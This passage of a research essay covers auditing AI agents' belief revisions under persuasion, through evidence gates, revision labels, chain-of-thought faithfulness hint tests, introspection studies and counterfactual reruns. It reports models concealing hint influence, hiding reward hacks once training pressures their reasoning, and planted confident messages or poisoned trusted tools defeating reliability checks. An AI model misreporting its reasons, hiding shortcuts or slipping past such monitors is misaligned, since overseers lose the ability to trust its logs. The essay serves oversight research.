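S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Suppose an agent starts with two arguments for the second supplier, each of strength 0.5, and its anchoring is 1. Each argument adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, so L is 0.81 and the stance is 0.38. The agent then receives a message containing an argument of strength 0.8 against that supplier. If uptake is 0.5, this argument subtracts ln 1.4, or 0.34, and the stance falls to 0.23. If uptake is 1, it subtracts ln 1.8, or 0.59, and the stance falls to 0.11.

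Two features would be useful in a revision log. First, repeating a claim three or five times left the stance unchanged in a controlled test, so the manager's third reminder would have no effect. Second, withdrawing an argument is simple because the software recalculates the stance from the arguments that are still active. Removing the argument against the second supplier brings the stance back to 0.38. An earlier version of the program mistakenly kept counting the contributions of arguments it had marked as inactive.

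The difficulty is that the extractor's instructions define an argument as any reason, anecdote, rhetorical question or personal feeling that someone uses to persuade. "I just feel better about the second supplier" would get a strength score and be added to the sum. That makes sense for simulating human debate, but it doesn't separate deference from new evidence. The strength score also measures how good an argument seems to readers, not whether it is true. On a sample of 100 arguments, the classifier's scores correlated with human quality ratings at 0.72, whereas a language model's scores showed almost no correlation (0.09).

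### Changes that the arguments do not explain

The designers also tested whether their formula could reconstruct how people change their minds. They used 2,495 records of participants in online discussions of controversial topics. Each participant had privately reported an opinion before and after the discussion. The software started from the initial opinion, added the arguments the person had received, and estimated the final opinion.

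Most participants (1,379) ended where they began. Of the 1,116 who moved, 542 went in the direction that the extracted arguments favoured and 400 went the opposite way. For the other 174, the arguments were too weak or too mixed to favour a direction. The extracted arguments therefore did not account for the direction of just over half of the changes.

For the participants who followed the arguments, assuming no change in opinion gave a typical error of 0.72 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the formula reduced it to 0.40. Across all participants, the formula reduced the error only from 0.489 to 0.466. The larger reduction also depends on hindsight, because the researchers sorted people into groups by their final opinions and fitted the formula's settings to each group.

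The 400 who moved against the arguments may have distrusted the speaker, thought of a reason of their own, or responded to something the extractor missed. This suggests using the calculation to check the agent's revisions rather than to determine them. If the recorded evidence favours the first supplier but the agent's stated probability moves towards the second, the overseer has a reason to look closer, however the agent labelled the change.

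The overseer would need the whole sequence of estimates for this. In a further analysis of the same records, the researchers found pairs of settings for 958 people that ended at the same stance after the same arguments. In 869 of those pairs, the two stances had differed by at least 0.20 at some point before the end.

### Weighting a change by its source

*Belief Engine* has no setting for how far to trust a particular speaker. The memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* does weight each statement by its reliability, r. On an ordinary benchmark of questions about long conversations, its Bayesian updating did no better than keeping the newest value, because every statement was assigned the same r.

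The system did much better once it estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, with "confirmed" raising the estimate and "I think" lowering it. In 48 invented scenarios with conflicting or outdated statements, it always gave the right current value. Simply keeping the newest value gave the right answer 67% of the time, and a language model that read every statement in order did so 90% of the time. But in 12 more scenarios, where the false statement was worded confidently, the system never gave the right answer. Anyone can write confidently, and a planted message beginning "Confirmed" received an average reliability of 0.96.

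The remedy is to cap reliability by where the statement came from:

r = min(provenance, content)

A web page from a channel with a provenance score of 0.2 can score at most 0.2, however confidently it is worded. In a simulation, 50 false statements from such a channel never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted ones. Keeping the newest value and taking a majority vote both failed every time.

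Sending more false statements didn't help the attacker because each one made the false answer less likely. With two possible answers, the formula multiplies the odds of what a statement asserts by r/(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.2. That is appropriate for a source that is wrong four times out of five, which would get an E in the Admiralty Code, but a source nobody can judge, an F, should leave the odds unchanged. With r at 0.2, a new account's report of a real data breach would make the system more confident that there was no breach.

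This probably explains much of the accuracy lost under the cap. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most noise. A rule that never treated a weak source's support for a claim as evidence against it would prevent the worst of this drop, and the 50 false statements would still have no effect.

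The cap fails if an attacker can get the false statement into a tool the agent trusts, because the statement then gets the tool's score. In the simulation, this attack succeeded every time. Only tracing each statement back to its original source stopped it, a practice ODNI also asks of its analysts. The study simulated this tracing but didn't build it, and assigned the channel scores by hand.

*Belief Memory* (2026) instead stores several candidate conclusions with a probability for each. It raises these probabilities using noisy-OR, a rule that treats each supporting item as a separate chance that the conclusion is true. This preserves the alternatives an agent considered, but if one report alone gave a conclusion a probability of 50%, three copies of it would raise that to 87.5% unless the system recognised them as copies.

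### When the model does not share the official belief

Alqithami states that the router controls the public record, not the model's private reasoning. If the manager's message has persuaded the agent to prefer the second supplier and the gate rejects the change, the official recommendation is still the first supplier. But the persuaded model still decides which documents to open next, which risks to mention and how to word the final report. *Operative Contexts* similarly distinguishes an agent's stored memory from the information that guides its behaviour.

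One response is to show the official belief to the model at every step. This can improve an agent's decisions. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), agents did better with an explicit belief about where unseen objects might be than with only a memory of what they had observed. Showing the belief also makes the model's statements match the record. When *Belief Engine* assigned GPT-4o-mini 21 stances on each of ten topics, another model's ratings of the resulting text correlated at 0.96 with the assigned stances.

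That result shows how well a model can express a view it has been given, which can both help and hinder an overseer. An agent that has been persuaded otherwise but states the official position looks exactly like one that holds it. It would be more useful to ask the agent for its own estimate before showing it the official one, and to store both. For actions that matter, the company can tie the action directly to the official belief, so that its purchasing software only places orders with suppliers recommended in the record.

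Pressure can also get past a gate by influencing the search for evidence. In the SciFact test, Alqithami let the persuasive messages influence the model's search queries. All 200 queries changed, and the retrieved documents overlapped only partly with the original ones. Accuracy barely changed, at 52.0% against 53.0%. But an agent with more time could keep searching until it found a document that agreed with the manager. The router would accept the document and issue a certificate listing it as the evidence, with no mention of the manager. Alqithami suggests that a contract could require searches for contrary evidence and a log of every query, but hasn't tested this.

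### Letting deference and recalculation through the gate

A gate that accepts only new documents as reasons for a revision would block both the corrected licence fee and the deference to the manager in the supplier case, even when the agent was right to change its answer.

Recalculation is the easier case. A token can hold a tool's output along with the program and inputs that produced it, so the agent can submit its old and new spreadsheets as tokens. The router reruns both, confirms the two totals, and checks that the quotation with the licence fee was already on file. This proves that the new calculation gives the new total, but not that it is the right calculation. The agents in Yang's vaccination runs that wrongly adjusted for follow-up visits would have passed this check. If the recalculation is an argument in words, the router has nothing to rerun and must rely on another model's judgment,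 which is prone to the kind of errors the SciFact classifier made.

On deference, Alqithami holds that reputation should count only if it arrives as a validated token. The contract could list whose opinions count, on which subjects, and how often each person has been right. Suppose the agent gives the first supplier a 70% chance of being secure. The head of security, who has been right four times in five, writes that it isn't. The router divides the odds by 4, from 7:3 to 7:12, and the probability falls to 37%. A second message from the same person changes nothing, because the router has already counted that opinion. The manager's opinion has no effect on this claim, because the contract lists the manager only for budgets.

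This weakens the guarantee, because opinions from people on the list can now change the official answer, and the proof covers only pressure from people who aren't on it. The router would also need information on whether the head of security's view rests on an audit it has already counted.

A contract with a separate trigger for each type of revision would also produce the label automatically:

| Label | What the agent submits | What the router checks |
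| --- | --- | --- |
| New evidence | A document or test result | Its origin and date, and whether it bears on the claim |
| Recalculation | The old and new working | That the new working gives the stated result, and that every input was already on file |
| Deference | A signed statement of someone's view | That the contract lists this person for this subject, and that the view hasn't counted before |
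| Withdrawn evidence | The retraction | That it comes from the original source; the router then recalculates without the withdrawn item |

Such a label shows which rule allowed the change, not necessarily what caused it.

For high-stakes changes, a contract can require several reviewers to sign. If each of three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, and honest reviewers never sign a false statement, requiring two signatures limits the chance of a false approval to 2.8%. That figure depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. Alqithami simulated groups of 25 agents that received five tokens, each with a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. When the errors were independent, a gate that needed three agreeing tokens reached 91.5% accuracy, the same as with no gate. A gate that needed all five reached only 51.1%, because it rejected so much good evidence. When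 a single error affected all five labels, accuracy was 84% at every threshold. Three reviewers that are copies of one model are probably closer to this last case.

A contract should also make it easier for an agent to lower its confidence than to raise it. An agent that notices a gap in its reasoning could go from 90% to 60% with only a written reason, but would still need a token to change its answer. Pressure could then lower the agent's confidence in a correct answer, but couldn't make it switch to a wrong one.

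Some revisions will match none of the triggers. Alqithami recommends a low-priority trigger for valid evidence that the contract doesn't cover. This trigger would leave the belief unchanged or lower confidence slightly. The router could also send these cases, and the proposals it rejects, to a person. Someone who saw only the official answers in the KAIROS test would not have known that the model had corrected 249 of its mistakes.

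## Whether the reason an agent gives is the real one

An evidence gate can confirm that the security audit is genuine, that the agent opened it, and that it contradicts the claim, but not that the audit changed the agent's answer. To measure how often stated reasons are wrong, researchers need to know the real reason in advance, so they plant a cause and check whether the model reports it.

### The hint test

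The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again in a fresh conversation with a hint added, for example that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch. The experimenter keeps only those cases and checks the model's written reasoning for a statement that the hint mattered. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases that include such a statement.

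If 300 of 1,000 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 210 of them, the rate is 70%. The other 700 answers don't count, so a model that follows almost every hint can still score well if its reasoning acknowledges them. A few of the 300 switches may also be due to chance, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes choose C without being influenced by the hint. In those cases, the reasoning is correct to leave out the professor.

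*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answers on difficult reasoning tasks without the model mentioning the suggestion in its explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

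### Hints from a professor and from a stolen answer key

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. One kind only moved that answer to the top of the list, so it added no text for the model to acknowledge. The other five kinds changed 10,276 answers.

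Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. The second accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. This method gave a rate of 82.6%.

| What the hint said | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase matching, then a panel |
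| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to the Sonnet judge, models were least likely to acknowledge the two social-pressure hints (the earlier answer and the professor) and most likely to acknowledge the two that involve breaking rules. Young suggests that admitting deference may conflict with training that encourages independent reasoning, whereas safety training encourages models to point out ethical violations. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

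The other scoring method ranks the professor hint highest. The two methods differ by 43 points, probably because the reasoning almost always mentions the professor but presents the professor's opinion as decisive only about half the time. In the other cases, it might mention that the professor says C, work through some chemistry, and conclude from the chemistry that the answer is C. Phrase matching counts that as an acknowledgement, but the judge doesn't. It is hard to tell which is right in a given case. When Young compared scoring methods on the same cases, agreement on the professor hint was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

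A revision label is closer to what the judge looked for, because it has to name the cause, not just mention it. By that standard, deference may be the label most often missing. The omission would be easy to overlook, because the log would list the manager's message among the things the agent read but give another reason for the change.

However, the study can't show that models report deference less faithfully than new evidence, because it included no real evidence for comparison. All five hints state an answer without giving facts to work it out from, so by the test for choosing labels, all these switches were deference, whether to a professor, an answer key or the model's own supposed past view. The hints were also always wrong, which may matter a great deal. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of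 the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An agent like that would mostly fail to report deference that led to a correct answer. Those omissions would still mislead an overseer counting how many parties independently support a recommendation.

Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, by the judge's count. Model size explained almost none of this variation. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model did better than the older one, so current models may do better still. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A company would have to measure its agent's rate with its own model and log format, because it can't rely on a published one.

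### What reaches the visible answer

Reasoning models produce private reasoning and an answer that the user sees. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched each separately for words connected with a hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed that hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Private reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
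| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme model. Its reasoning contained the keywords in 93% of cases, but none of its 819 answers did. Qwen3.5-27B had them in the reasoning alone in only 19.6% of cases. Models mentioned the professor hint most openly, with keywords in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases and in neither in 2.4%. That fits the phrase-matching column above, since both methods count words.

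The 55.4% probably overstates how much the models left out. The keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for unrelated reasons in thousands of words of reasoning. The models were also asked only to select an answer, and leaving out the reasons is different from giving a false one. A compulsory field for the source of a change is a more direct question, and neither of Young's studies included one.

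Still, an overseer should keep the private reasoning alongside the log wherever the model's provider makes it available. A program could then flag every entry labelled "new evidence" or "recalculation" if the model discussed someone's opinion in the reasoning just before it. That would catch many of the cases in which a model mentioned the influence privately, but none of the 11.8% in which it didn't mention the influence at all.

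A model may also fail to report a cause that appears in its private reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added fragments to models' reasoning with instructions to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein's. Some fragments gave a mild justification, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name, and others declared a hatred of humans. The fragments affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them. This resembles the inserted line about double-checking in the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues. An agent that fills in its log from memory could leave out a reason recorded in its own transcript.

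### Reasoning that uses a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A language model's computation runs through many components at once, and a written account has to compress it. An explanation that leaves out the professor's hint may still cite chemistry that contributed to the answer.

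They first reproduced the usual result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that hadn't mentioned the hint. One test replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes, which it should if the reasoning mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Another test makes the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

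Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata, or when black squares marked the suggested answer, more attempts barely raised this chance. They take the rise under the professor hint as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it.

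The rise itself is weak evidence for this. If every attempt has a chance q of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

which increases with k for any q between 0 and 1. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of attempts would reach 89% after 16. The contrast between kinds of hint is better evidence, because it suggests that for some influences the model almost never produces an explanation that names them. An overseer normally has one log from one run, so the 13% matters more than the 89%.

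Their third experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x and reasoning c. Adding the hint gives a new question, x_h, and the reasoning the model writes after reading it is c_h. Then:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The hint's direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning, and its indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning it produced.

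Suppose the agent at first gives the second supplier a 30% chance of being the better choice. When it sees the manager's message with its old reasoning, it gives 40%, so the message's direct effect is 10 points. When it sees the reasoning it wrote after reading the message, but not the message itself, it gives 55%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. The agent might discuss contract terms in that reasoning and never mention the manager.

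For the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't name the professor. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B also showed significant indirect effects in several settings, although with metadata hints Qwen's reasoning steered it away from the hinted answer. So in many of these cases, the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't only a justification added afterward. The model that judged whether explanations mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

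This is a good defence of written reasoning as an account of how the agent got from the message to its answer. Such an account can be useful even if it leaves things out, but the label is meant to name the source of the change, so it fails if it omits that source. The agent in the example could write "recalculation: contract terms", and the contract terms really would have moved its answer. The overseer would check the contract, find the reasoning sound, and wrongly count the agent as a second, independent vote for the manager's choice.

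Zaman and Srivastava call the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. They argue only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. They also point out that an explanation can pass the test by mentioning a hint that had no effect. A revision log can likewise label a change as deference when it wasn't, and an overseer who trusted that label would discount properly weighed evidence.

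### Whether a model can tell why it changed its answer

People often can't give the real reasons for their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

A more recent experiment came close to asking people for revision labels. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who were updating an opinion chose their reasons from a list that included their peers' ratings, their peers' arguments, further thought of their own, and new information from outside the experiment, such as news or friends. One group had a bot among its peers. That group chose peers' ratings and arguments more often than the control group, as one would expect, but it also chose outside information more often, although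 the bot was the only difference between the groups at that stage. The researchers suggest that participants may have meant facts and sources the bot had cited. If so, they attributed what a peer had told them to outside information, even though the list offered the two as separate reasons.

A model's label is more than a guess only if it depends on the cause. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this condition grounding, meaning that changing the internal property a report describes would change the report. The paper also requires the report to be accurate, to draw on the model's internal state rather than text it has already produced, and to arise from some representation of that state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise requires a grounded report to name the true cause. It proposes a test, which requires access to the model's internals,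 that measures whether the behaviour and the report share a mechanism inside the model.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found that models have some knowledge of how they make decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, using random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. After training, they had the models choose on each character's behalf and, in separate conversations, asked how heavily the models were weighing each attribute.

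The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 without the training. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Giving the models correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences they already had.

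These results are encouraging for fairly old models. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained, and the reports describe a general tendency. An agent could know that it usually gives managers' opinions little weight and still be wrong about how much weight it gave one on a particular occasion.

Other tests of introspection may not measure it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two. In the first, models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, but classifiers that could see only the input did just as well. In the second, models have to detect tampering with their internal states, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from a manipulated input. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the overall evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed.

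Training can produce reports that are accurate but don't depend on the thing they report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports led models to rely on signals that were correlated with the thing they reported but played no part in causing it. Suppose a company trains its agent on logs where every revision that followed a manager's message was made out of deference. The agent can get every label right by checking whether a manager sent a message. It will then also write "deference" when a manager's message and an audit arrive together and the audit alone caused the revision. Altering the models' internal values and training them to report the altered ones worked better, particularly on data unlike the training examples. The equivalent for revision labels would be training cases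 in which the same message is always present but causes the change only some of the time.

Since such shortcuts are possible, a simple check is to have a second model read the same transcript and label revisions whose causes the experimenters know. If the second model is right as often as the agent, the agent's label contains nothing that an outsider couldn't infer, and the overseer might as well use the second model, which isn't justifying its own conclusion.

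### Training models to admit faults

Even an agent that can identify the cause may not report it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether training a model on examples of simple mistakes followed by honest admissions makes it more likely to confess. The results suggest that this training may also make a model more likely to admit a hidden objective. However, the objectives came from the prompt, and the results might differ for objectives instilled by training. The technique also helps only with what a model can put into words, so it would not lead an agent to report that the manager's message changed its belief if the agent has no access to that fact.

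Deference isn't usually a fault, and rewarding an agent for every report of deference would teach it to report deference whether or not it had deferred. Zaman and Srivastava raise a similar concern about training models to name planted hints. They mention a method that trains models to disclose when they exploit flaws in their grading, but note that the method's tests closely resembled its training data, so it is unclear whether the honesty generalises.

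A safer approach is to reward correct labels, whichever cause they name. Trainers could plant the cause of each revision, then give one point for a correct label and subtract one for a wrong one. If half the revisions were caused by deference, an agent that always wrote "deference" would average zero. Nobody knows the true cause in ordinary work, so labels can't be scored there, and the trainers would have to hope that the accuracy carries over.

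### What happens when a label carries a penalty

An overseer who finds too many "deference" entries in the log might want to penalise them. Google researchers analysed a training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, and their results suggest what could follow (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). They looked at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that get a good grade without doing the task as intended.

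During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 shortcuts to about 46 out of 126. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

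A penalty on "deference" labels would give the agent a similar incentive to misreport its reasons. The agent could avoid the penalty by deferring less or by reporting less deference. Changing the reports is easier, especially if the people who grade the agent's work like it to agree with them. The overseer would see fewer deference entries and could easily conclude that the agent was deferring less.

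The analogy is weak in several places. Google's model could stop mentioning shortcuts, whereas an agent with a compulsory type field has to fill it in. It would presumably choose "new evidence" or "recalculation", which is worse than silence because the overseer would then check the wrong thing. But the agent must also support those labels with a document or its old and new working, so software could reject some of the false ones. An agent that had a real audit to cite would still pass the check.

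Deference is also often correct, whereas shortcuts are always unwanted, so a penalty could discourage the agent from listening to the head of security as well as from giving in to the manager. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that teaching a model not to yield to pressure can make it worse at updating on evidence. An agent that learns to avoid the label might therefore ignore people who bring it facts.

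Google's figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model, and even at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Cheng also reports that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, so other models might respond differently. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as the optimisation was light. A mild, brief penalty may do no harm, but nobody has established how mild it would need to be for revision labels.

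The penalty would also have to affect the agent's training. Reading "deference" entries more closely trains the agent to hide them only if the reviews become part of its reward, or if the agent can tell from its instructions that such entries cause trouble. Companies may not notice when reviews become part of the reward. The online essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and that the same error affected earlier models before anyone found it. Commenters disagree about whether this changed the model's behaviour. One argues that the reward in those tasks depended only on whether the model had finished the job, and another replies that a grader who could read the reasoning would naturally mark down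 any stated intention to cheat.

The essay proposes a check that would work equally well for revision logs. The company alters only the reasoning in a sample of training runs and sees whether the reward changes. With a log, it would change the recorded reason from "deference" to "new evidence" in runs where nobody planted the cause of the belief change. Any difference in the reward would mean that the agent is being rewarded for preferring one label over the other.

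## Testing labels by changing what the agent saw

In the hint tests, researchers knew why an answer had changed because they had planted the cause. In ordinary work no one does this, so an overseer who wants to know whether the security audit caused the agent to change its recommendation has to rerun the agent without the audit and see whether it still changes its mind. These counterfactual reruns are impractical for every revision, but overseers can use a sample of them to estimate how often the agent's labels are right.

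Reading the transcript would take less work, but a transcript shows only what came before the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best transcript-reading model identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time, though newer models may do better.

### How to run the audit

Suppose the agent labelled a revision "new evidence", and its log also contains someone's opinion on the same claim. The overseer can check the label in six steps:

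1. Draw revisions at random, with a fixed number for each label, so that a rare label gets enough cases.
2. Restore the agent's files, tools and conversation to the moment before the evidence or the opinion arrived, whichever came first.
3. Run the agent forward from there under four conditions: with both, with only the evidence, with only the opinion, and with neither.
4. Repeat each condition many times, because a model can answer the same input differently.
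5. Count how often the revision happens under each condition.
6. Compare the counts with the label, using a rule written down in advance.

A test that removes an input has to remove every copy of it. If the manager sent three messages making the same point, deleting one may change nothing because the other two remain. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every agent in a team has an identical twin, so removing agents one at a time gives none of them credit.

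The starting point of the rerun also matters. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a chosen decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and compares repeated samples of that decision. An overseer could do this at the moment of the revision, which takes little compute and gives the runs no time to diverge for unrelated reasons. But if the agent has already written notes about the manager's message, deleting the message leaves the notes in place, and Zaman and Srivastava's experiments showed that a hint can have much of its influence through the reasoning it prompted. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one search result at the step where it appeared and lets the agent continue from there, so later notes can't contain it. An audit of revision labels should likewise delete the message at the step where it appeared and rerun the agent from there.

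Restarting that early also avoids a mismatch between the conversation and the world. If the agent cancelled the first supplier's demonstration because of the manager's message, deleting only that message would leave the demonstration cancelled with nothing in the conversation to explain why.

With forty documents in the log, there are too many combinations to test them all. Shah's tool can narrow the search by resampling the agent's decision at each step and running the agent forward from there. Resampling an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because every later step is resampled too, so Shah looks for the last step where resampling still changes the outcome. The inputs to remove are those the agent read just before that step. The reruns need mock tools, because with real ones, eighty reruns could email the supplier eighty times.

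### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent switched its recommendation from the first supplier to the second after reading the security audit and a message from the manager, and labelled the change "new evidence: the audit". The overseer runs each condition 20 times.

| What the agent saw | Runs in which it switched | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit and opinion | 19 of 20 | 95% |
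| Audit only | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Opinion only | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Neither | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The audit adds 75 points when the opinion is absent (80 − 5) and 60 when it is present (95 − 35). The opinion adds 30 points without the audit (35 − 5) and 15 with it (95 − 80). The average effects are:

evidence: (75 + 60) / 2 = 67.5 points

opinion: (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points

Together they add up to 90 points, the whole difference between seeing both inputs and seeing neither. Averaging over the orders in which the causes could have been added is a method from game theory called the Shapley value, which Shah also uses. Simpler methods get the total wrong here. Removing one input at a time from the full run gives 60 and 15, which leaves 15 points unexplained. Adding one at a time to an empty run gives 75 and 30, which counts the same 15 points twice. Those points are the overlap between the two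 inputs, and the Shapley value splits them evenly by convention, so the even split tells us nothing new about the agent.

When a result needs two causes together, the errors reverse. Each cause looks fully responsible if the other stays in place but seems to have no effect if the other is missing. Shah built an artificial case in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third.

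The results support "new evidence" as the main label. "Deference" alone would be wrong, since the agent usually switches without the opinion. "Recalculation" would also be wrong, because an agent that had found its own mistake should have switched fairly often with neither input. But the opinion alone was enough to make the agent switch in about a third of runs, so the original label is incomplete and the record should add "deference" as a contributing cause.

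With 20 runs per condition, the margin of error on each average effect is about 15 points either way, so the opinion's effect could be anywhere from 7 to 38 points. With five runs per condition, the margin would be about 30 points, and the overseer couldn't tell whether the opinion had any effect.

More runs would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show why the agent switched in the logged run. Out of every 100 runs with both inputs, 95 end in a switch. If we assume that neither input ever prevents a switch, the agent would have kept its old answer in 60 of those 95 without the audit, and in 15 without the opinion. These two groups may overlap, because the agent may have needed both inputs in some runs. In another 15 to 30, either input would have been enough, and in the last 5 the agent would have switched with neither. The logged run was one of the 95, but the four rates can't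 show which of these groups it belongs to. If either input would have been enough, "the audit caused it" and "the opinion caused it" are equally good descriptions, but an agent filling in a form with room for one cause has to pick one of them.

The overseer can also check the labels the agent writes during the reruns. The opinion-only runs had no audit, so an audit can't have caused any of their seven switches. About one would have happened with no input at all, and the other six should be labeled "deference". If the agent labels them "recalculation", the overseer has good reason to doubt its other labels.

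An overseer can also keep a message's wording the same and change its sender. If the agent adopts "they aren't secure" from the manager but not from an unknown account, it is responding to who holds the view. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call this a provenance swap. They cite work by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and attributed the identical words to a user, a tool or stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to one of these sources than when it appeared as their own reasoning.

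### Checking that the rerun matches the original

Restoring an agent from a snapshot may not return it to the state it was in before. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed script, so differences between runs couldn't come from a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed always matched each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

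The snapshot had left out the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every restored copy matched. The final scores had been identical all along, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

Reruns of a language model often can't match the original run exactly. According to Shah, hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic depends on how the provider batches requests. The overseer can still check the setup by rerunning the agent with nothing edited. If the agent switches in only 10% of reruns with both inputs present, either the restoration missed something or the original revision was largely luck, and the overseer shouldn't attribute the change to any input.

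Luck is a particular problem because an audit only looks at revisions that happened. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced single replies in a model's conversation history with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. For each of 60 conversations, they reran the edit with the largest effect twice at temperature 0. The effect was of the same kind (better, worse or unchanged) all three times in only 43 of the 60. They also reran some conversations without any edit, and counted only improvement beyond the improvement seen in those reruns.

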